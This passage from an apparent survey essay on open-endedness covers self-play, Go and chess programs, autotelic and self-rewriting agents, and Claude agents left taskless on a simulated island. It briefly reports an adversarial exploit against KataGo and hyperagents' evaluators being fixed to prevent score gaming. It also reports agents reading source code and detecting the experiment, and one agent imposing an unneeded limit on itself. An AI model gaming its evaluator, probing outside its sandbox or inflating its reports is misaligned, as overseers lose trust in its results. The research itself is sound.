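3. After another 75 million, the seekers bring ramps to the shelter and jump in.
4. After 10 million more, the hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
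5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
6. The hiders lock all the boxes before they build.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents can ride a box because the simulator lets them propel themselves even when they are off the ground, and a box that an agent holds beneath itself moves with it. The designers had not foreseen box riding when they wrote this rule.

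Competition alone wasn't enough to produce the whole sequence. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout of the world less during training, fewer stages appeared. When they used much less experience for each update of the network, training never reached the fourth stage.

Box riding also bears on the argument from Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman that algorithms cannot find new uses for objects. These agents had no human games or writing to learn from, and their designers hadn't thought of using a box as a vehicle. Defenders of the argument could reply that the simulated world contained few kinds of object and action, or that the seekers rode boxes to see the hiders, which was the purpose their designers had given them. It would be weaker to reply that box riding was already implicit in the simulator's equations, because wedging a door with a screwdriver is implicit in the laws of physics too,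 and people still get credit for thinking of it.

The agents' skill with boxes also carried over poorly to other tasks. Baker and colleagues gave them separate tests of memory, navigation and construction, and let them keep learning. On several tests, including construction, they learned faster or did better than agents without the hide-and-seek training, but the advantage was modest.

### What Go players learned

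New strategies that a machine finds may be useless to people if nobody can understand them. Go provides unusually good evidence of whether people learned from a machine, because historians have collected move-by-move records of professional games.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It compared each move with the one the program KataGo would choose in the same position. If KataGo gives its own move a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human's move 52 per cent, the human's move scores 97 out of 100. Average scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available.

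They also identified the first move in each game at which the sequence of moves so far matched no earlier game in their collection. Players began to leave known sequences sooner. Before the change, these novel moves scored on average about 0.61 points lower than other moves by the same players at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

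Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement in professionals' play. Shin and colleagues found that the roughly 60 per cent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice had also improved. So had moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position too new to have been memorised. The scores do depend on KataGo's judgement, though. KataGo is far stronger than any person, but a player who learned to share its mistakes would also score well.

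Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment suggests that they did. *Computers and chess masters*, which summarises earlier research on Go, reports that Korean players who had no access to such programs during their army service did not improve significantly, whereas their peers with access did.

AlphaGo may have changed how people play less than the excitement over it suggested. Beheim analysed 118,348 games played between humans since 1600, looking mainly at the first two moves. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared, whereas young Japanese professionals had introduced several in the early 1930s. This is compatible with the findings about move quality, because a player can open in the usual way and play differently ten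 moves later. For example, the early corner invasions that professionals adopted from AlphaGo would mostly not change the first two moves.

Some of the change was also just copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that since 2017, when a program similar to AlphaGo Zero became public, human moves have matched those of such a program much more often.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

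Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero's chess network and teach them to people (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

For each candidate idea, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They then looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line. To find the useful patterns, they tried teaching each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero through example positions, and this eliminated 97.6 per cent of them. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because the network's activity on human games could account for them about as well as its activity on AlphaZero's own games.

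Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the remaining ideas. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas, without being told what the ideas were. The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 after, and all four improved. Scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas in the study, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

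In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

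With so few players and no comparison group, the result is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied equally strange but unrelated solutions would help separate these explanations.

Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero's final goal is the same in every position and only its intermediate goals vary. The grandmasters already shared that final goal and were learning new intermediate ones.

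In *Diversifying AI* (2023), another DeepMind team, led by Tom Zahavy, tried to get more varied chess from AlphaZero. They trained a group of players and rewarded them for winning and for playing differently from one another. As a group, these players solved twice as many hard puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero. The variety helped, but the players developed it because the researchers had added it to the reward.

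### Where self-play leaves gaps

A program can become far stronger than people through self-play and still lose to an amateur. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo and similar systems, and it found ways of winning that look like poor play. In the best-known one, the attacker lures its opponent into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The opponent's estimate of its chance of winning stays high until it is nearly too late. Hughes and colleagues note that these strategies are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

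A person who understands capture would see the danger to the ring. The program's estimates are reliable mainly for the kinds of position that self-play produces, and neither side had been trying to build such rings. An opponent that improves along with the program tests it only on the strategies that opponent tries. The defeats are evidence that the program's knowledge of capture has more gaps than its results against professionals would lead us to expect. They are weak evidence about its goals, because a program can pursue a win steadily and be wrong about how to get one.

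### A definition of open-endedness

Researchers often call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a more exact definition. A system produces a sequence of things, called artifacts, and an observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Here $\ell(t,T)$ is the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance.

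The system is *novel* to this observer if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

No matter when the observer stops studying, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that she would predict even less well.

The system is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is learnable for an observer if seeing more of the earlier artifacts always helps her predict a given later one. It is open-ended for her if it is both novel and learnable.

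Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first displays random noise from a fixed distribution. Once an observer has learned the distribution, nothing on the screen surprises her more than anything else, so the television stops being novel. The second switches from time to time to a new, arbitrary distribution. It can keep surprising her, but the distributions she has already seen don't help her predict the next one, so it isn't learnable.

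Suppose a Go player studies successive versions of a program and tries to predict how later versions will play. The made-up errors below satisfy both conditions.

| Versions studied | Error on version 2 | Error on version 3 | Error on version 4 | Error on version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 1–2 | | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1–3 | | | 10 | 20 |
| 1–4 | | | | 10 |

The errors grow along each row, as novelty requires, and shrink down each column, as learnability requires. The rule behind these numbers, $\ell(t,T) = 10(T-t)$, shows that this pattern continues forever, which a finite table cannot show. The player is always off by 10 points on the next version, so she keeps learning without ever catching up.

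This form of learnability is strict, because every further artifact she studies has to lower her expected error. Hughes and colleagues also suggest a weaker form, in which further study only has to be unlikely to increase the error.

### Why AlphaGo counts as open-ended but narrow

Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of AlphaGo produced by training as its artifacts. As evidence of novelty, they note that expert players found AlphaGo's moves improbable and yet lost to it. As evidence of learnability, they write that people can improve their win rate against AlphaGo by studying it. They cite Shin and colleagues for this, but that study measured the quality of moves in games between people, not results against AlphaGo.

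The chess study comes closer to measuring learnability, because the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero's moves better after seeing examples. But all the ideas they studied came from one trained network. To apply the definition fully, researchers would have to save versions throughout training, have players study the early ones, and measure how well the players predict each later version's moves. The existing evidence makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that AlphaGo was open-ended to professionals for a time.

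Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo narrow because it can't combine knowledge from different fields or act outside Go. The rules of Go make it feasible to search for new strategies but also restrict what the search can find. Hughes and colleagues add that people find the results new and learnable largely because people invented the game.

Whether self-play is open-ended also depends on the observer. Go has a finite number of positions, and therefore a best possible strategy. An observer who knew that strategy, and judged each version of AlphaZero by its results against that strategy, would find none of them novel. An average player would find the program novel early in its training, but its play would eventually become too strange for her to learn from.

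AdA is more general than AlphaGo because its tasks vary so much. During training, an observer sees it acquire one ability after another, in an order they can follow because of how the tasks are selected. But the new abilities began to level off after about a month, so Hughes and colleagues call AdA open-ended over that period. They think its progress would almost certainly have leveled off even with ten times as much computing power, because the range of tasks and the size of its network limited what it could learn.

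Hegelich and colleagues claim that a fixed purpose eventually leads to a ceiling. AdA did approach a ceiling, but enlarging its network or adding tasks let it handle a wider range of tasks. Its limits therefore seem to have come from the size of its network and its set of tasks. A better test of the claim would keep one purpose fixed while continuing to enlarge both.

### Open-endedness and goals

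The definition of open-endedness refers to artifacts, an observer and her errors, but not to the system's goal, so a system can satisfy it while its goal never changes. If AlphaGo was open-ended to professionals, it was so while pursuing the same kind of win throughout self-play. Calling it open-ended contradicts the claim that a machine with a fixed goal can produce only what its makers expect, but not Dreyfus's claim, which was about where the goal comes from.

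A system can also change its goals without being open-ended. A program that picked a new goal at random every morning would be like the television that keeps switching channels, because yesterday's goal would not help anyone predict today's. An accountant who quits her job because she has discovered that she wants to grow vegetables has formed a new goal, but if she then grows them the same way for thirty years, her neighbours will soon have nothing more to learn from watching her.

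Hughes and colleagues allow that a system could be its own observer, and they suggest that AlphaGo was one in a sense, because it learned from surprises in self-play. This answers Boden's complaint that a person usually has to choose which of a program's results to keep. But AlphaGo judged its discoveries by whether they helped it win, and people had supplied that standard.

Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to decide how she will measure her errors before she knows anything about the system. That choice determines what counts as interesting. Without this requirement, she could ignore what the system produces, invent something of her own and call the system open-ended. The requirement is sensible, but people who study something often come to care about features they hadn't thought of measuring. A professional Go player might start by asking only which of AlphaGo's moves win,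 and later become interested in how it judges influence. Under the definition, she would then be a different observer, so the definition can't describe a change in what one observer finds interesting.

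## Systems built to generate their own goals and tasks

Self-play gives a program a changing series of opponents, but people choose the game and decide what counts as a win. Some other systems select their own practice tasks, and a few also generate the test of success. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines an agent as *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and learns to reach them. The definition excludes programs that only earn extra reward for surprising observations, because they may explore widely but don't represent a goal that they could reach or miss.

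### The parts of an autotelic agent

A program that sets its own goals for a robot arm moving a cube on a table needs a space of possible goals, such as every spot on the table where the cube could end up. It also needs a generator that proposes goals from this space, a rule for selecting among them, and a test of success for each one, such as whether the cube is within a centimetre of the chosen spot. The program then has to practise reaching the goals. A single policy can learn all of them if it takes the current goal as an input along with the state of the table.

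Colas and colleagues write a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, such as two coordinates on the table, and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. The agent observes the table, selects a goal, acts, and stores what happened. It then uses $R_g$ to calculate its own rewards and trains its policy on them.

The program can also learn from failed attempts. Suppose the arm tries to push the cube to the left edge and the cube stops in the middle. The attempt gets no reward under the original goal, but the program can change the goal to "cube in the middle" and recalculate the rewards, so the attempt becomes an example of success.

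Designers usually supply most of these parts. The survey counts an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if people defined the set of possible goals and the tests for success. The survey found only a handful of systems that learned every part.

Whether an agent counts as autotelic can depend on how we describe it. Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games, chooses at the start of each episode how to balance the game's rewards against rewards for exploring. Its developers didn't describe this balance as a goal, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 is autotelic if we do, and if we count the mechanism that chooses the balance as part of the agent. Its behaviour is the same under either description. We could redescribe XLand's task generator and the agent it trained in the same way. The label therefore depends partly on what we count as part of the agent, and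 calling a system autotelic doesn't settle whether it has formed a goal.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent learns little from practising a goal it has already mastered and may learn nothing from practising an impossible one. Many autotelic agents therefore select goals by *learning progress*, the rate at which their performance is changing. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) used this rule for a simulated arm that could reach for a point, push a cube, pick it up and place it, or stack it on another cube.

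In about a tenth of its attempts, the program tests itself on a randomly chosen kind of goal. Its competence $C_i$ at goal $i$ is the share of the last $l$ tests that it passed. After $n$ tests of that goal, its learning progress is

$$LP_i(n) = C_i(n) - C_i(n-l)$$

With $N$ goals to choose from, it selects goal $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

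where $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 that guarantees every goal some practice. The made-up results below show the rule at work with $l = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Goal | Passes in the 10 tests before last | Passes in the last 10 tests | Learning progress | Probability of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point (mastered) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Push a cube that is out of reach (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
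| Stack two cubes (improving) | 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.93 |

The arm practises stacking almost all the time, because stacking is the only goal on which its results have changed. It occasionally tries the other goals to check that it can still reach and that the cube is still out of reach. If reaching later drops to 7 passes out of 10, the learning progress for reaching becomes −0.3. The formula uses the absolute value, so reaching and stacking each get a probability of 0.48, and the arm relearns how to reach.

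Colas, Fournier and their colleagues found that the arm moved on to more complex kinds of goal as it learned. It also handled forgetting and impossible goals better than a version that chose its goals at random.

Learning progress is hard to measure, though, as *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes. If success at a goal depends on a coin flip, the agent can't improve at it, but success rates in two batches of ten tests will typically differ by about 0.2 through luck alone, which makes the goal look almost as promising as stacking. Batches of a hundred tests reduce this difference to about 0.07, but the agent then takes ten times as long to notice real progress. The rule still handles chance better than a common alternative, selecting goals of intermediate difficulty, because an agent that looks for goals it reaches half the time could practise coin flips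 forever.

### Finding the exit without looking for it

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the goal from the search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes their best-known test, in which an evolutionary program breeds neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The maze has dead ends near the exit, and the right route first leads away from it. If the program takes the obvious approach and breeds the networks whose robots get closest to the exit, it favours robots stuck in dead ends and eliminates those that have started on the right route.

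Novelty search instead scores a network by how different its behaviour $x$ is from that of other networks, past and present:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

The $\mu_i$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours, and in the maze the distance between two behaviours is the distance between the robots' final positions. Once many robots have reached a dead end, stopping there scores low, so evolution favours robots that end up elsewhere. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while scoring robots by their distance from the exit found it in 3.

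*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison in an even more deceptive maze. Novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs, while scoring by distance and a random baseline both failed in every run. Random variation alone therefore can't explain novelty search's success.

This is good evidence that a system can reach something its criterion doesn't include, sometimes more reliably than a system that aims for it. It is weaker evidence that a system can form goals, because nothing in novelty search treats the exit as special. People notice when a robot reaches the exit and stop the search. They also chose to compare robots by their final positions, so a robot that reached a familiar corner by an unusual route would not count as new.

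### Inventing problems along with their solutions

Other systems invent tasks and learn to solve them at the same time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011) searches for a new task paired with a change to its own problem solver. The unchanged solver must fail at the new task, and the changed solver must succeed at it and at every earlier task. PowerPlay tries simple pairs first and keeps the first that passes. In early experiments with a small neural network, it frequently reused what it had learned for earlier tasks and favoured new tasks that required few changes to the network. The method protects old skills, but the easiest task it can't yet do may be dull, such as a slight variation on the last.

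POET (2019), which Lehman and Stanley developed with Rui Wang and Jeff Clune, generates obstacle courses while training two-legged walkers to cross them. It alters existing courses, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump, and keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better. One walker had learned to cross flat ground with a knee dragging. A copy moved to a course with stumps and learned to stand up, and its descendant then returned to the flat course and replaced the original. As in the maze, POET solved hard problems by way of problems that didn't seem to lead to them. When researchers used the same learning method to train walkers directly on POET's hardest courses, the walkers stayed far below the score that counted as success.

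Absolute Zero (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. A single model proposes small programming problems and tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer, so nobody has to supply problems or solutions at this stage of training. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, the model's reward for proposing it is

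$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1-\bar r & \text{if } 0 < \bar r < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\end{cases}$$

A problem the model solves once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. Unlike learning progress, this formula measures only a problem's current difficulty, not change over time, so it also rewards problems that the model can only guess at and never gets better at solving.

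The training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 15.2 percentage points, although the model had practised only programming problems. "Zero" refers only to the data for this stage, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code.

By the end of 2025, researchers had extended the approach from short puzzles to whole software projects. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, by Wei, Sun and colleagues, describes a model that plants bugs in real code and learns to repair them.

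### Goals in words

Many goal generators learn from situations the agent has already encountered, so they mostly propose similar goals. Language can help overcome this limit, because known words can be combined into goals the agent has never reached. Colas and colleagues describe IMAGINE, a system that finds patterns in the goals it knows and recombines them. For example, such a system could use "grasp the red ball" and "push the blue ball" to propose "push the red ball".

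Voyager (2023) relied on a language model, GPT-4, to propose its goals in the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 suggested each task based on the player's inventory and progress, wrote code to carry it out, and judged whether the code had worked. Voyager stored successful code for reuse and collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier language-model agents. But its prompt set one overall goal for all the tasks it chose, which was to discover as many diverse things as possible.

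What an agent does with less guidance depends heavily on its underlying model. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) instructed an agent to propose its own tasks, let it read and write files, and encouraged it to be curious. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and several programs that checked for square numbers, all common exercises in the text such models learn from. It sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded completing it. By contrast, in *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) saw much stronger models invent activities as different as bowling and physics experiments without any instruction to generate goals.

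A system with many goals also takes too long to learn the complicated ones from scratch. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between a language model and a much smaller network. The language model breaks a goal into steps that the small network can probably manage. When a sequence of steps succeeds, the small network trains on the whole sequence until it can reach the goal directly. The language model can then use that goal as a single step towards a harder one.

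Carta and colleagues tested HERAKLES on 17 goals in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. After training, it collected four pieces of wood, a goal it had never practised, in 91 per cent of attempts, compared with 55 per cent for the best rival method. But it made a wooden pickaxe, a goal it had practised, in 47 per cent of attempts, compared with 75 per cent for one rival.

Carta and colleagues present HERAKLES as a method for autotelic agents, but they assume that the goals and success tests already exist. During training, a sampler based on learning progress chose which goals to practise. HERAKLES adds to what an agent can do with a large set of goals, but they leave generating those goals to future work.

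### The regress objection

An autotelic agent picks its own goals, but it does so by a rule that a designer wrote. If the agent can change that rule, it must use a second rule, which a designer also wrote. Adding a third level only means that a designer wrote the third rule. On this objection, the agent never really sets its own goals, because every goal it adopts depends on a rule that came from outside.

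The objection describes existing systems accurately, as a list of what people fixed in each one shows.

| System | What it chooses or invents | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| CURIOUS | Which kind of goal to practise | The kinds of goal, their success tests and the learning-progress rule |
| Novelty search | Which networks to breed from | How to measure the difference between behaviours |
| PowerPlay | Tasks, and changes to its solver | The form a task can take and the test a new pair must pass |
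| POET | Obstacle courses | The types of obstacle, the range of acceptable difficulty and the reward for walking |
| Absolute Zero | Programming problems | The three types of problem, the interpreter and the reward formula |
| HERAKLES | Steps towards a goal | The set of goals and their success tests |

People who leave a rule out of a program may still influence the system's behaviour through the other parts they design. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) tests whether a method that doesn't define novelty can match novelty search in the same mazes, and reports competitive results. Novel behaviour emerged as a by-product of the environment and the objective function, both of which people had designed.

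### Systems that can change their own rules

Schmidhuber's self-rewriting Gödel machine was an early attempt to avoid a stack of levels. It starts with a utility function, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and its own code. It rewrites itself when it finds a proof that an immediate rewrite would yield more expected utility than continuing to search. The rewrite can replace the proof searcher or the utility function, so no separate, unchangeable program controls the one that changes.

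The hardware stays fixed, and the machine can replace its utility function only if the change counts as an improvement under the current one. Häggström's paperclip maximiser changed its goal under the same condition. The machine is further restricted by having to prove that a rewrite will help before making it. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some truths about a sufficiently rich formal system cannot be proved within it, so the machine may have to pass over rewrites that would help. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, call such designs impractical in real-world settings.

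Zhang and colleagues build on the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which replaces proofs with tests. A coding agent produces altered versions of its own code, tries them on programming tasks and keeps the working ones as starting points for more. However, a fixed step written by people determined what each agent should improve. Zhang and colleagues observe that adding another level to improve this step would begin an infinite regress. A hyperagent is instead a single program with one part that does the task and another that can rewrite code, including its own.

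They tried this on several tasks, including predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers. Accuracy on papers outside the training set rose from 0 to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for an existing AI reviewer. The starting score is misleading, because the first agent scored 0 only by giving its answers in the wrong format. A comparison version that could not change its rewriting part still had a median score of 0, so the ability to change that part mattered.

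Another experiment tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics, kept their rewriting part fixed, and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, these hyperagents produced graders with a median accuracy of 63 per cent, while the original hyperagent's graders stayed at 0. Transferring only the rewriting part gave almost the same gain, but transferring only the part that did the old tasks gave little. Without anyone writing these features for them, some of the evolved programs had acquired a record of scores across versions and a memory of which changes had helped.

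This is strong evidence that a system can improve its own method of improvement, but the evidence that such gains keep compounding is weaker. When hyperagents could keep changing themselves during the grading task, those with earlier experience reached 64 per cent and those without reached 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the robotics task, the hyperagents wrote reward functions from which a simulated four-legged robot learned. They had practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. Their rewards nearly always led it to jump and scored slightly better than a reward that directly measured the test's criterion. As in the maze, aiming directly at the target wasn't the best way to reach it. A machine had written another learner's success criterion, but people had set the task and decided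 how to score it.

Hyperagents cannot change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments they also couldn't change how the system selects which versions to develop further, though Zhang and colleagues report early attempts to allow this. They fixed these parts partly for safety and partly to stop the system from gaming its evaluation, since the easiest way for a program to improve its score is to change the evaluator, if it can, so that it always gives full marks.

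This is close to Bundy's proposal, in his comment on Boden, of a space that contains the rules for changing itself. Hyperagents can change the rules for producing new versions, but not the rule for judging which versions are better.

### Whether the regress is a limit

Zhang and colleagues accept that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, and Nachkov and colleagues deny that absolute open-endedness exists. If the objection is only that a machine's goals start from something the machine did not choose, it is correct, but it also applies to people, who begin with inherited drives and an upbringing they did not choose. Colas and colleagues trace the human habit of discovering skills to evolution, and tracing a person's goals back to genes is the same kind of regress as tracing a machine's goals back to a programmer.

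The objection would separate machines from people if a fixed starting rule restricted the goals a machine could come to pursue more than what people start with restricts theirs. Whether it does depends on the rule. A rule that chooses among four kinds of goal can never produce a fifth, but one that combines words into goals can produce new ones indefinitely, even though it is just as fixed. Anyone who claims a limit therefore has to name a goal that a machine following the rule could not adopt or keep.

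An agent that selects goals only by learning progress could take up gardening, but unlike the accountant who took up growing vegetables for good, it would almost stop once its harvests levelled off, no matter how large its space of goals. This difference from people comes from that particular rule. A designer could add a second rule that makes a goal more likely to be selected the longer the agent has pursued it, much as the music program came to favor its first piece.

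A harder problem is how a system should judge changes to its own standard. If a new standard has to satisfy the old one, as in the Gödel machine, the first standard keeps its influence. If it doesn't have to satisfy any test, the change may be as arbitrary as the music program's favourite. People seem to manage something in between, perhaps because they have several conflicting standards and other people argue with them. A pharmacist may care about short queues, her patients and her own evenings, and she can use any of these to criticise the others. A programmer could build a system that uses several standards to revise one another, but the hyperagents had a single evaluator that they could not change.

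Unlike evolution, designers write a selection rule for a purpose. This may affect who deserves credit for what the machine does, but it doesn't affect which goals the machine can reach. Parents also decide much of what a child practises, often with a purpose in mind, and we don't conclude that her adult interests belong to them. But the child can give up the piano at sixteen and decide that her parents were wrong about what makes a good life. A hyperagent can't reject its designers' standards in this way, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately prevented it from changing its evaluator.

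## What agents do when they are given no task

An autotelic agent has a component designed to propose or select its goals. Cloos and colleagues left that component out. They gave an ordinary coding assistant a simulated body, placed it on an island that did not exist when its model was trained, and assigned it no task.

### Thirty hours on an island

The assistant was Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. Thirteen agents, all called Eko, each spent thirty hours alone on its own copy of the same island, which had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They received a text list of every object's name, position, shape and colour, but no images. Nobody scored what they did, and they could act only through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

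Every hour, a program restored the island to its original state and restarted the assistant with an empty conversation. Only the agent's folder of text files survived. The folder included a log of past events and a file for knowledge and techniques. The model's weights never changed, so an agent could keep what it learned between sessions only by writing it in those files. Each session opened with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent ended its turn, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

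The researchers also gave each agent access only to its folder and the island. In earlier trials without this restriction, some agents read the island's source code. Others inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and started taking notes on what it was testing.

The thirteen agents soon began doing different things. Four built towers of ten or more blocks. Eight reached the top of the Spire, a column too high to jump onto from the neighbouring hill, by stacking cubes against it or using the rock as a step. Agent 9 mounted the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. When it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart in the ring's memory. Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026) reports that after another agent's tower collapsed, the agent arranged three of the fallen blocks into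 a piece it called "Hubris". Some agents rested, answering the automatic messages with a single full stop.

Agent 12 laid out a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It checked its notes for the shapes it had already made, then chose a new one, such as an anchor, a butterfly or an hourglass. An agent that chose goals by learning progress would have almost stopped making figures once they were no longer improving.

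Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four signatures of play: made-up rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake. In one example of a made-up rule, Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and hopped around the whole ring without touching the ground. The researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

### A cancelled record

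In its 22nd hour, agent 10 tried to juggle two cubes. It threw one straight up, threw the other a tenth of a second later, and used the pick-up command to catch each cube before throwing it again. Its script reported success in all ten rounds. The agent called the result "bulletproof" and built a monument to it.

The agent then ran the script for fifty rounds, and it reported fifty successes in 2.4 seconds. But a cube thrown at that speed takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, so fifty real rounds would take around two minutes. The agent wrote that it had been grabbing the cubes within about 80 milliseconds of releasing them, while they were still within reach. It cancelled the record and added a pause between rounds. The pause was too short and the second round failed, so the agent lengthened it and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds.

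Agent 10 rejected a count of fifty that passed the test in its own script, though nobody had asked it to check. A program that was only trying to raise the count would have kept that result. The stricter standard Agent 10 applied was what people ordinarily mean by juggling. The agent had found that its measure was bad and replaced it with a better one, without changing what it was trying to do.

### What the notes were worth

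To test whether the agents had learned anything, the researchers gave each of the thirteen an assigned task and an hour on a new island. They compared the results with those of thirteen otherwise identical agents whose memory files held only the blank templates.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Agents with none |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
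| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing anything | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar heights, all above 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes, a rule the researchers had hidden in the island for agents to discover. If experience made no difference, a split as uneven as 8 against 2 would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

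The memory-erasure experiments are better evidence of what caused the improvement. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock technique from agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. The researchers chose three agents and ran each version five times per task, so the results show that particular notes mattered to particular agents, but not how often this happens.

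Neither comparison shows that playing is a good way to learn. The inexperienced agents had no practice, so thirty hours of assigned exercises might have helped at least as much. Even one hour could be enough to make the main discovery. One inexperienced agent built two towers, wrote that this was the maximum possible, and went exploring. It found a new cube near the rock, threw the rock again to see whether more would appear, and finished with five towers.

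Experience also hurt some agents. Agent 7 had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing them worked better. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this belief. Agent 12 had labelled as "verified" a claim that jumping barely lifts the body, and had advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. It never set foot on a raised platform, either during its thirty hours or in the tests. Agent 12 had imposed this limit on itself, since climbing was possible on the island and the researchers had not forbidden it. Its advice also made the mistake hard to discover by discouraging it from trying.

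### A throw the designers didn't know about

An agent standing on the ground cannot throw a block quite high enough to land on the Spire. Six agents discovered that they could throw much higher while jumping, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed.

Agent 1's standing throws of a block peaked at a height of 19.6. A throw during a jump reached 32.2, about six units higher than the agent had predicted, and it proposed that the block was inheriting some of its body's upward speed. The extra height might instead have come from releasing the block higher up. A throw on the way down from a jump could distinguish the two explanations, because a higher release would still raise the peak above that of a standing throw, while inherited speed would lower it. Agent 1 predicted a lower peak, made the throw, and measured 16.3, which supported its proposal.

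The simulator's code confirms the explanation. A thrown object's velocity is

$$\vec v_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}}$$

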